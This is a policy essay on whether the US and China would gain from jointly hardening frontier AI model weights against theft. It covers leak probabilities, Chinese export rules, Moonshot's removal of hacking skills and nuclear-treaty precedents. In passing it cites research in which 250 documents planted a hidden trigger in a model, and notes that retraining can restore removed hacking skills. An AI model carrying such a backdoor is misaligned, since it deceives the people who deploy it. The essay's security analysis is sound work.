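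What governments have been willing to give up is better evidence, and neither Beijing nor Washington has yet given up much to reduce the danger. Webster observes that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and did not, so officials presumably found the risk acceptable. Washington relies on voluntary testing, and leading US labs are still open to attack by foreign intelligence services.

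### Which country a leak would hurt more

Terrorists with a stolen American model might hurt China more than the United States, although the attacks of September 2001 make it natural for Americans to think of themselves as the main target. Organisations that Anthropic trusted had time to use Mythos to repair their own software, while American developers bar Chinese firms from their models. For this reason, ChinaTalk expects China's leading companies to suffer disproportionately if a Chinese lab publishes an equally capable model. It also calls the cybersecurity of Chinese state-owned companies notoriously poor.

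Webster agrees that China is vulnerable, but he thinks another hacking tool may change officials' sense of danger less than outsiders expect, because the country already felt exposed to hackers. He also doubts that officials much fear dissidents using AI to organise, because getting online in China involves several layers of identity checks and surveillance. ChinaTalk's fictional security officials worry that Xinjiang separatists could get the same hacking tools as the state. Surveillance inside China would do little about separatists operating from abroad.

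A contagious biological weapon would spread across borders, so neither country could count on the other to be the main victim. The same is true of a war that began by mistake. Chan warns that terrorists might disguise a cyberattack as the work of another state, and he proposes a hotline so the two governments could check with each other before responding.

The laggard might benefit if a thief posted the leader's weights online, because Chinese labs could then download them without spying. The worst case for the laggard is a thief who keeps the model to himself and uses it. If the laggard's government expected most thieves to publish the weights, it would have less reason to help prevent leaks, although it would also have to protect its companies from everyone else who had downloaded the file.

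### Why the less protected lab matters most

A terrorist who wants a dangerous model doesn't care which country it comes from and will look for the one that is easiest to get. Chan calls this problem "safety arbitrage" when he discusses models with weak guardrails, and it also applies to weights with weak security.

Suppose terrorists have a 0.01 chance each year of stealing the leader's weights and a 0.10 chance of stealing the laggard's, and that the two thefts are independent. The chance that neither theft happens in a given year is 0.99 × 0.90, or 0.891, so the chance of at least one is 0.109.

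| What the states do | Leader's yearly chance | Laggard's yearly chance | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.109 |
| Leader achieves perfect security | 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Laggard matches the leader | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 |

The leader can't bring the total annual risk of a leak below 0.10, however much it spends on its own labs. The chance of at least one leak over five years is about 44% with no change, but falls to about 10% if the laggard matches the leader's security.

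The laggard's model is less dangerous because it is months behind. Suppose a leak of it would do a fraction f of the harm that a leak of the leader's model would do. If the harm from a leak of the leader's model counts as 1, perfect security at the leader removes 0.01 of expected harm and hardening the laggard removes 0.09 × f, so hardening the laggard is still worth more whenever f is above one ninth. If a model becomes dangerous only once it can do some particular thing, such as break into most corporate networks, f might be close to zero until the laggard's model can do it too, and close to one from then on.

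The leader therefore needs the laggard to harden its weights, so the laggard could ask for technology, chips or other concessions in return for security that protects both states. This is the main point missing from the asymmetry argument, which covers only what the laggard loses when the leader's weights become harder to steal.

These probabilities are invented, and the real order could be the reverse. Chinese labs may be harder to infiltrate, as Arnold thinks, and their closeness to a watchful government may also help protect them from criminals. In that case the laggard would need the leader to harden, which is also a reason to sign. The calculation favours an agreement whenever one state is much less secure than the other, whichever state that is.

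A deal between two states can't control what happens elsewhere. If each state's chance of a leak fell to 0.01 but a lab in a third country had a comparable model and a 0.10 chance of losing it, the chance of at least one leak would be back up to 0.118. This is why Zheng wants bilateral cooperation to grow into a wider non-proliferation system.

### What the laggard protects for itself

China also has secrets to guard, even though its labs publish so much. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba held back its best Qwen 3.6 model, Webster notes, although it resumed publishing the weights of its largest models with Qwen 3.8. A company that makes its money by selling access to a closed model loses customers if criminals steal the weights and offer the same model for less.

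Cheung and Wang explain that Beijing values open weights partly because government, financial and military users can run a model offline and train it further on classified data. The retrained versions are secret, even though the original model is public. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so a foreign intelligence service that stole one of these versions might recover some of the classified data.

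Beijing appears to have this danger in mind. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), China's draft rules would ban the export of core technology from models trained on key sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence and core government affairs. An export ban restrains companies that would willingly hand over the technology, but it doesn't stop spies. Stopping them requires the same isolated networks and staff vetting that American labs need.

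The American government has little use for a weaker model, but other governments might want one. Webster asks whether Chinese officials would be content for a model as capable as Mythos to reach China's other adversaries, or criminals who could cause trouble anywhere. Keeping such a model from those adversaries and criminals would benefit China even if the United States promised nothing.

This weakens the laggard's bargaining position. It can win concessions only for hardening it would not have done anyway, so the more it gains from hardening, the less reason the leader has to offer them. But these gains also make the laggard more likely to keep its promise to secure its weights, because breaking that promise would expose its own secrets.

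### Guarding weights while similar ones are free

The main objection to hardening is that it protects capabilities that anyone will soon be able to download. If Chinese labs publish models only a few months behind the American frontier, a patient terrorist can wait for one of those instead of stealing weights.

Chinese firms have strong reasons to keep publishing their model weights. They have too few chips to both train new models and serve all the users they could attract, so they let others run the models. Foreign customers may also refuse to send their data to a Chinese company. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu whom Cheung and Wang quote, says people in the American market "just don't accept your API", meaning Zhipu's own online service. Li also says that publishing a model can make a company famous and bring in paying customers later.

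Publishing models does seem to bring in money. Sharma reports that Moonshot's revenue from paid access tripled after it published Kimi K3, whose licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. Alibaba uses its free models to attract customers to its cloud business. Publication also helps China's chipmakers, which can adapt their products to models that people already use. Eight of them had a DeepSeek model running on their chips the day it came out.

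Estimates of how far published models trail in hacking vary even more than estimates of the general gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, combines many tests into an index. It finds that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open model on the list, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. A test by the evaluation company Vals found a much smaller gap, with a DeepSeek model only slightly behind Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers to a limited set of users (K-News, *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом*, 2026). Barry's index draws on more evidence, but the Vals result suggests that on some tasks a terrorist would hardly have to wait for a published model to match the best closed ones.

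A published model can also become more dangerous after its release. The Wire China article cites research showing that people with limited computing power and varying expertise can improve open models and direct them towards harmful uses in hacking and biology.

### Beijing's move towards tiered release

In 2026 Chinese officials and scholars began to discuss withholding some models. At a May meeting held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed dividing open-source AI into tiers, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers would only have to register basic technology, but they would submit frontier technology to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle would not publish technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to forbid the release of any weights that someone could use to work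 out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon. By late July China's state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to the general public through a commentary account it runs.

On 16 October, China's government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports (Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). It invited comments until 15 November and required companies to register exports of those technologies in the meantime. The draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malware, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find security flaws.

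The rules for open release are mild, however. 谢 and 黄 report that companies publishing AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, issued more or less on filing. The controls don't cover technology that is already public or access through a website or app, but installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad counts as an export. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as a distinction between using a model and transferring the technology behind it.

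Six days after the announcement, an account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account's assurance that AI companies could keep commercialising their products as usual. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times commentary, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is letting open releases continue while making clear that it can stop them. That seems fair, since officials now have advance notice of releases and a legal means to stop one.

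Whether they would use it depends on what they come to fear. Webster thinks they might change their minds if researchers showed in a laboratory that AI could help design a new pathogen, or if the world blamed a Chinese model for a major cyberattack, much as it blamed China for Covid. But they might respond by requiring labs to remove dangerous material from training instead of forbidding publication. Chinese experts have also told him that being six months behind gives Beijing a warning, since the Americans should encounter any new danger first. This gives a laggard another reason to want the leader's weights secure, because if terrorists stole the newest American model, China could face the danger before it had any warning.

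In July, four ChinaTalk writers gave odds on what would happen to the first Chinese model to match Mythos. Three put the chance that the lab would simply publish it at 20%, 35% and 45%. Two of them thought a staged release, starting with ministries and trusted companies, was more likely, and the third thought it equally likely. The fourth writer thought the state would most likely keep the model secret. All four wrote before the October draft, which makes an unrestricted release look a little less likely but does not rule it out.

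### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A lab can also limit what a model knows and then publish its weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training data and practice exercises while trying to preserve its general coding skill. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

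Moonshot then tested the model on finding and exploiting real software flaws (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The published model solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. Kimi K3, released only three months earlier, had solved 33.3%. The version without the cuts therefore scored 57.2 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and the cuts removed 9.5 points, or about a sixth, of that gain.

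K3.1 Pro probably kept so much of its hacking ability because breaking into software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it, and the model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model on hacking material to try to restore what Moonshot removed.

One lab's restraint also achieves little while its competitors publish open models. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks, so anyone choosing an open model for hacking could pick that one. Moonshot has a commercial reason to make this comparison, but it illustrates why a common standard would work better than voluntary cuts. Kimi K3.1 Pro is still encouraging, because a Chinese company gave up some of its model's ability to limit what strangers might do with it, and said so publicly.

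Moonshot has trained a version of K3.1 Pro that is better at hacking than the one it published. If it kept the weights, a thief who took them would get the capabilities the company cut from the public model. A lab that filters its public models therefore needs good security for the unfiltered ones.

### What hardening adds under open and restricted release

While Chinese labs keep publishing their weights, hardening the leader's weights delays terrorists' access to similar models. A terrorist who stole the leader's newest model on its release date would have its hacking abilities six or seven months before he could download something similar. Suppose hardening cuts his yearly chance of success from 0.04 to 0.01, the invented figures used earlier. If the wait for a comparable open model is 6.5 months, hardening prevents an average of about six days of early access a year (0.03 × 6.5 months).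 If Beijing withheld comparable models for two years, hardening would prevent about 22 days (0.03 × 24 months).

The six-day average includes a small chance of losing several months. Those would be the worst months to lose, because defenders use the period after a new model appears to find and repair the flaws it can exploit. By the time an open model catches up, many of those flaws should be gone from well-run systems. Hardening also protects models that no lab intends to publish, such as an unfiltered version or a model that a ministry has retrained on secret data.

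If the laggard releases its models openly, the leader's hardening gives the laggard modest protection against terrorists. The laggard's hardening protects the leader even less, because the laggard already publishes most of what a thief would want. A limit on what labs publish would protect both sides more than hardening does, and it would be easier to check. Loke and Casper point out in The Wire China that anyone can download an open model and test whether it meets an agreed standard, without trusting the other country or having access to its labs.

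If Beijing moves its strongest models into a restricted tier, terrorists will have to steal a copy instead of waiting for a free one, and the calculation with two labs will apply in full. Chinese labs that have been publishing their best models may have had little reason to protect them strongly, so the chance of a leak could be high just as the weights become worth stealing. The leader would then have the most to gain from the laggard's hardening. But it could no longer download the models to test what they can do, and it would need another way to learn whether the laggard was guarding them.

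## How states that were behind have treated agreements that fixed their position

According to the asymmetry argument, a state that is behind will refuse an agreement that keeps it behind, or will sign one and cheat. China has faced several such choices since 1963, first over nuclear weapons and later over cyber espionage. It refused the first agreement and accepted the others, and the United States accuses it of breaking some of its promises.

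Some American officials expect China to refuse such agreements. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy towards China in the Biden White House, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that Beijing sees arms control as a tool the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. His host, Sebastian Mallaby, had just visited China and found academics and company heads more open to discussing the control of AI. McGuire is partly defending his own decision, because he helped to run the policy of restricting chip sales to China, which assumed that Beijing would not cooperate in good faith. China's responses to agreements other governments have offered it are better evidence than either man's impression.

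### The treaty China refused in 1963

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. All three already had the bomb, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty let them go on testing underground. China had no bomb yet. Underground tests are harder for a beginner, so by signing, China would have given up the easiest way to prove that its first bomb worked.

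China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and urged Pakistan not to sign, or to sign only with conditions. The *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a counter-offer under which every country would destroy its nuclear weapons, close its foreign bases and end all tests, including underground ones. China then had no nuclear weapons and few foreign bases, so it would have given up little under this proposal.

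Less than 15 months later, on 16 October 1964, China exploded its first bomb. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued that day, called the treaty "a big fraud" meant to preserve the monopoly of the three nuclear powers. It pointed out that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since the treaty was signed. The statement was propaganda, but its complaint about unequal sacrifice was accurate.

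China wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons, and neither Soviet warnings nor an American offer persuaded it to join the test ban treaty. The Soviet Union had already cancelled its help with nuclear weapons in 1959, so it had little left to withdraw. In August 1963 Moscow argued that two or three bombs would solve nothing for China and would exhaust its economy, according to NZPA-Reuter's *China’s Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*. Three years later, by China's account, an American ambassador asked whether it would consider a mutual promise, linked to the treaty, not to use nuclear weapons first. China had made that promise on its own in 1964 and had asked the nuclear powers for a similar one, but it called the American offer a fraud to lure it into the treaty, as the New Zealand Press Association's *Limited Test Ban* reported in June 1966.

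### Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows nuclear weapons only to the five states that had exploded one before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire them. China's test in 1964 put it among the five, but it stayed out of the treaty for more than two decades. According to *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, from the state broadcaster CGTN, Beijing in the 1970s regarded the treaty as a conspiracy by the two superpowers to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

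Premier Li Peng announced in August 1991 that China would sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "in principle". France had said earlier that year that it would sign, which left China as the only one of the five declared nuclear powers not committed to the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*. China joined in March 1992. The Takshashila Institution's *China’s Interface with the Non-Proliferation Treaty* attributes the change to China's growing familiarity with the subject and its wish for a better image after its economic reforms and the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989.

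China's case is a weak test of the asymmetry argument, because the treaty set no limit on China's arsenal. China gave up the freedom to help other states build one, but it was slow to give that up in practice. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for centrifuges that enrich uranium. After American protests, China promised in May 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) describes how China gradually tightened its export controls.

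### A test ban that favoured the leader

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, however small, required more of China. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, counts 45 Chinese tests up to that year, against 715 by the Soviet Union and 1,054 by the United States. China's instruments had also been cruder. Weapons designers use data from past tests to calibrate computer simulations, so a state that has run few tests has less data to use once testing stops. *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy* therefore concluded that a ban would constrain China's programme more than those of the other nuclear states.

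China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) anyway, on the day it opened for signature. But it had carried out one or two tests a year during the negotiations, although the United States and Russia had already stopped, according to Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*. Its last test came on 29 July 1996, hours before the final round of talks began. France broke its own moratorium to carry out six more tests before the treaty was concluded. A laggard that expected to give up stealing weights on a fixed date would have the same reason to steal more before then.

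#### Why China signed

When China stopped nuclear testing, it said that 30 years of effort had given it a small but effective force for self-defence (summarised in Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*). Zou Yunhua (1998), in *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, adds that the government's first priority was economic development, which required peaceful surroundings. A state that planned to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation could manage with a modest arsenal.

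Other writers put more weight on reputation. *Coercive Engagement* argues that the United States got China to accept a relative loss without material threats or payments. Beijing had for decades called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons, and the United States and its allies held it to that position. In *Social States*, Johnston uses China's conduct in security institutions between 1980 and 2000 to test whether taking part in them can lead a state to cooperate against its material interests.

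The Japan Times' sceptical commentary *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999) suggested a more practical bargain, citing Japan's partial suspension of aid and a reported American offer of technology for simulating tests. It predicted that China would not really abandon testing. In *US can untie the nuclear knot* (2014), Sha, China's chief negotiator, also writes of American pressure but does not mention anything offered in return.

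India's decision helps to separate these explanations. Like China, India was far behind and faced a treaty that nearly everyone else supported (the UN General Assembly approved the text by 158 votes to three). But India had tested only one device, in 1974. It refused to sign, and in May 1998 it carried out a series of tests. India had other objections, including the lack of any timetable for the nuclear powers to disarm. Still, the comparison suggests that concern for its reputation was not enough by itself to make China sign, and that China could act on that concern because it already had an arsenal it considered adequate.

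#### What China resisted

China argued harder about inspections than about the ban. The Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian think tank, explains that China did not want states to use their own intelligence to trigger an inspection, since the United States and Russia had far better satellites and sensors. China also wanted each inspection to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member executive council, or 34 members, but the final text requires only 30.

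Neither China nor the United States has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which cannot enter into force without both. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator, said soon afterwards that Chinese ratification was "only a matter of time", and in 2014 he said that China would definitely ratify if the United States did. China has accepted the ban in practice but made its full legal commitment depend on that of the United States, the leader in this case.

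### Whether China has kept to the test ban

Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that in February 2026 a senior State Department official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing for larger ones. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded two small tremors 12 seconds apart near China's Lop Nur test site.

Washington estimates the explosion at the equivalent of 10 tons of TNT. An explosion in a large cavern sends a much weaker signal into the surrounding rock, and Rombach says this can make it appear at least 20 to 40 times smaller. If China used a cavern, the real yield was therefore 200 to 400 tons or more, which would be too large for the experiments the treaty permits. The second tremor could have been the cavern collapsing. Rombach takes the accusation seriously but considers the evidence inconclusive.

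The CTBTO, which monitors the test ban, cannot settle the matter. It says its sensors can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, and that both events were far below that (CTBTO, 2026). The treaty provides other ways to investigate smaller explosions, but only once it is in force. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), Ambassador Li Song calls the accusation completely groundless because the monitors had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test. His conclusion is too strong, because the network cannot rule out an explosion too small for it to identify.

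If the accusation is true, China has cheated, but only with tests too small for the monitors to identify. Had it kept testing openly at its earlier pace of one or two tests a year, it would have carried out another 30 to 60 by 2026, roughly doubling its record. Rombach reports broad agreement among experts that China would benefit most if the major powers resumed full testing, so it has given up something valuable for three decades even if it has cheated on a small scale. American reports since 2019 have also raised suspicions about Russia, which inherited the results of 715 tests. If both countries cheat, being behind cannot fully explain why.

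China could do more to answer the charge. Like Russia, it declined the Biden administration's invitation to observe the American test site in Nevada, although in 2026 it was reportedly the first to suggest reciprocal visits to nuclear facilities (CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026)).

### The promise not to steal trade secrets

The closest precedent for a promise not to steal weights is the one Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015. They said that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. Both countries made the same promise, but China was behind in most advanced industries and had far more to gain from such theft.

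China agreed under threat of sanctions. In May 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions against foreign hackers and those who profited from their work, and by late August officials were telling reporters that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi, who was due in Washington within weeks, sent his most senior security official ahead to negotiate, and the United States never imposed the sanctions.

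In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye reported that 72 groups it linked to China had broken into fewer than ten networks in May 2016, down from about 60 in February 2013. However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his campaign against corruption and pressure from Washington. It warned that the remaining groups had become more selective. Part of the drop may also reflect hackers becoming more careful, since FireEye could count only the break-ins it noticed.

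According to the United States, the restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a long hacking campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems. Officials called the campaign a breach of the pledge, which China denied. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and American tariffs had left China with less to gain from restraint, though nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether that was the reason.

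In his 2026 testimony to a US congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn recalls the optimism of 2015 and says he hears much less of it today. He thinks China's Communist Party treats hacking as one of several tools for acquiring American technology, alongside recruiting experts and buying data.

The 2015 pledge was also limited to theft for commercial advantage and did not cover ordinary espionage. That gap matters for AI because a frontier model is both a commercial product and a possible weapon. Lohn notes that the best models now offer a tactical advantage in hacking, and that China could learn what the restricted Mythos can do only by stealing it. An intelligence service that took the weights for this purpose could claim that it had kept the pledge. The accusations of distillation since 2024 raise a similar difficulty; Lohn is unsure whether American law counts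 distillation as economic espionage.

### Keeping weapons from terrorists

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 shows that states behave differently when an agreement is aimed at someone else. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, two months after A.Q. Khan, the best-known figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution, which binds every UN member, forbids states to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires them to pass laws against such efforts, account for and guard dangerous materials, and control their borders and exports.

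China voted for the resolution, although it had a veto and a much smaller arsenal than the United States. It first insisted that the sponsors remove a reference to intercepting suspicious shipments, because it feared this would allow the American navy to stop ships. Pakistan, which then held a seat on the Council, also voted in favour, but said it would never accept inspections of its nuclear facilities. Both could agree because the resolution did not restrict the weapons of existing nuclear states. Poorer states without such weapons had more reason to complain, since they had to pay for controls imposed by a Council that nuclear powers dominated.

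The resolution is better evidence of what states will promise than of how well they guard anything. A committee collects reports from governments but cannot inspect their facilities or punish them. More than 180 states have filed at least one report. A government can truthfully list its laws in a report even if its laboratories are easy to rob.

McGuire says the United States quietly cooperated with the Russians during the Cold War on permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming a warhead without a code. Each side wanted to be sure that the other's weapons could not be stolen or used by a rogue officer. This resembles helping a rival secure its model weights, though a code lock, unlike weight security, does not make it harder for the other side to spy.

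### What the decisions have in common

| Agreement | Did China expect to catch up soon? | Was it threatened or paid? | Could others check? | Did the danger come from third parties? | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Yes, its first bomb was close | It rejected an offer in 1966 | Easily, for tests above ground | To the other powers, China was the third party | Refused |
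| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1992 | It already had an arsenal | Mainly a better reputation | Partly | Yes, from new nuclear states | Joined, and tightened exports slowly |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Not in test data | Diplomatic pressure, with payments disputed | Only larger explosions | Partly | Signed, and denies a secret test |
| Resolution 1540, 2004 | Hardly relevant | Very little | Mostly through states' own reports | Yes, from terrorists and smugglers | Voted in favour |
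| Cyber pledge, 2015 | Over a decade or so | Threatened with sanctions | Poorly and late | No | Signed, and denies a later breach |

Laggards do not always refuse or cheat. China accepted a nuclear test ban that hurt it more than its rivals, and it has not tested openly for 30 years. But the two cases that most resemble a ban on stealing weights fit the prediction of refusal or cheating better. China refused to join the 1963 test ban treaty, which would have closed its own route to a capability it lacked. In 2015 it promised to stop taking technology that it still wanted, and the United States says China kept that promise for about three years at most.

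The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty closed a route to better weapons, and China most likely accepted it because its arsenal was already adequate. China lacked an adequate arsenal in 1963, when it refused to sign the partial test ban, and so did India when it refused to sign the 1996 treaty. This pattern suggests asking whether a laggard in AI thinks the models it can build for itself would be adequate.

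The four points of comparison are harder to separate. China readily accepted the agreements aimed at third parties, but these also required it to give up the least. The 2015 threat seems to have worked for a while and the 1966 offer failed, but one example of each proves little. Ease of checking did not make China more willing to sign, since it refused the treaty that was easiest to monitor. But ease of checking may have affected what China did after signing, because both accusations of cheating concern acts that are hard for outsiders to detect.

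All five decisions also came from one country, China, which changed greatly between 1963 and 1992. Zhao describes a shift from accusation and suspicion in the 1970s and 1980s to guarded support for arms control in the 1990s. Mao's government might have rejected the 1996 treaty whatever arsenal it had. India's refusal of the same treaty that year weakens this objection somewhat, but it is a single case.

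### Where weights differ from warheads and tests

A small nuclear arsenal can deter a much larger one, so China could stop at 45 tests. It is unclear whether any AI model would likewise be enough against a more advanced one. The laggard may feel as secure as China did in 1996 if a model six months behind the frontier can protect its networks and run its economy. But if each new model can defeat the defences built with the last one, the laggard is closer to China's position in 1963.

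A test ban stops the leader from testing too, whereas hardening lets the leader keep training better models. This difference is smaller than it looks, because the ban China accepted still let the United States improve, though more slowly, by learning about its warheads in other ways. The United States has carried out 34 experiments too small to start a chain reaction, and Rombach reports that it spends $10 billion to $16 billion a year maintaining its arsenal without test explosions.

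Cheating is easier with model weights than with weapons, because a weapons programme usually needs a series of tests and each one is another chance to get caught. If monitors had a 20% chance of detecting any one test, they would have an 89% chance of detecting at least one in a series of ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A single successful theft can deliver a whole model, so at the same odds the thief would escape detection 80% of the time. A laggard that wanted every new model would have to keep stealing, and its risk of getting caught would rise in the same way.

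Counting does not help much either, because a thief can copy weights without removing anything. Resolution 1540 relies on careful records, which let a government notice that a warhead or a kilogram of plutonium is missing. The weights also belong to companies, some of which publish them, while governments own the warheads and keep their designs secret.

Reputation may also deter states less from copying models than from testing nuclear weapons. China signed the test ban in front of nearly the whole world, after decades of speeches for disarmament, and another explosion above the detection limit would have embarrassed it. A state that secretly copies a model risks embarrassment only if someone can prove it. The Americans brought charges in 2018 only after years of investigation.

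The laggard's choice is easier in AI partly because a stolen model may not be trustworthy. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and he thinks Chinese officials are well aware that a developer could build in behaviour they would not detect. A state that steals a bomb design can have its physicists check it, but nobody can yet check a large model so thoroughly.

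The other difference is that a laggard in AI would gain less by refusing. China rejected the 1963 treaty, which left it free to test in the atmosphere, and it did so the following year. A laggard that rejects mutual hardening cannot stop the leader from hardening its own weights. The refusals of 1963 and 1996 may therefore make a laggard in AI seem more likely to refuse than it is.

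## On what terms the state behind would gain by agreeing

A laggard could gain from mutual hardening if the terms gave it enough protection or other benefits to make up for losing the chance to steal the leader's weights. The United States and China have announced no such terms, but in 2026 they began official talks about AI. Washington said one aim was to keep advanced models away from terrorists.

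### The talks of 2026

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two governments would agree on a "protocol" for AI, chiefly to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* reports that he explained the decision to talk by saying that "the Chinese are substantially behind us" but have a very advanced industry. Because America led, he said, it would start from its own practices and values "and then roll those out to the world".

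Beijing confirmed five days later that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue, but described it differently. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun speaks of development, governance and common welfare, but does not mention non-state actors. China's Commerce Ministry warned about such actors in October, so the omission does not prove that Beijing was unconcerned about them.

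US and Chinese officials met in Manhattan on 20 September as part of their existing trade consultations. Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Beijing had wanted to reopen the subject of those controls more consistently than any other.

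Xi Jinping was in Washington later that week, and both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by the end of November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither quoted passage mentions model weights, theft or espionage. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. On 28 September Guo said that China was willing to keep talking but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (*China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, Xinhua, 2026).

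Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards, Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent named one specific result, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither Trump nor Bessent mentioned a promise to protect weights or to stop spying on labs. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military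 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

### What the talks reveal about the asymmetry argument

The talks disprove only a crude version of the argument, that a state that is behind will not even discuss keeping AI from terrorists. China joined the dialogue after Bessent had announced both that purpose and America's lead. But talking requires little of a state, and as far as the public record shows, nobody asked China to give up stealing weights or to secure its own labs. The subject may be missing because Beijing resisted it, Washington never raised it, or both preferred to begin with something easier.

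Bessent's remark is more informative about the leader. If he meant it, Washington is talking because it feels ahead, and it might lose interest if the gap closed. That would fit the models of AI races in which the leader is the reluctant party. But he was speaking on American television and may only have wanted to assure viewers that talking was no concession.

The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggested that the US and Chinese governments define red lines on several matters, including model theft and use by non-state actors. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) considers this too ambitious for the next phase. It proposes that technical experts meet regularly to compare ways of testing models and reducing risks, without either side trading concessions. Red lines might follow once the two sides trusted each other more.

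The forecast has held up well, since the talks have so far produced exchanges of views and a hotline. But if hardening would hurt the laggard more than it helped, exchanging views would not change that, and one of the two states would have to offer different terms.

### Security that stops terrorists but not the best spies

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should protect the weights of the most advanced models from "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states). But MAIM, the paper's scheme for deterrence by sabotage, requires spies who can see into a rival's labs. Meeting both aims requires security that keeps out rogue actors but not the most capable intelligence services. The nearest level on RAND's security scale is SL3.

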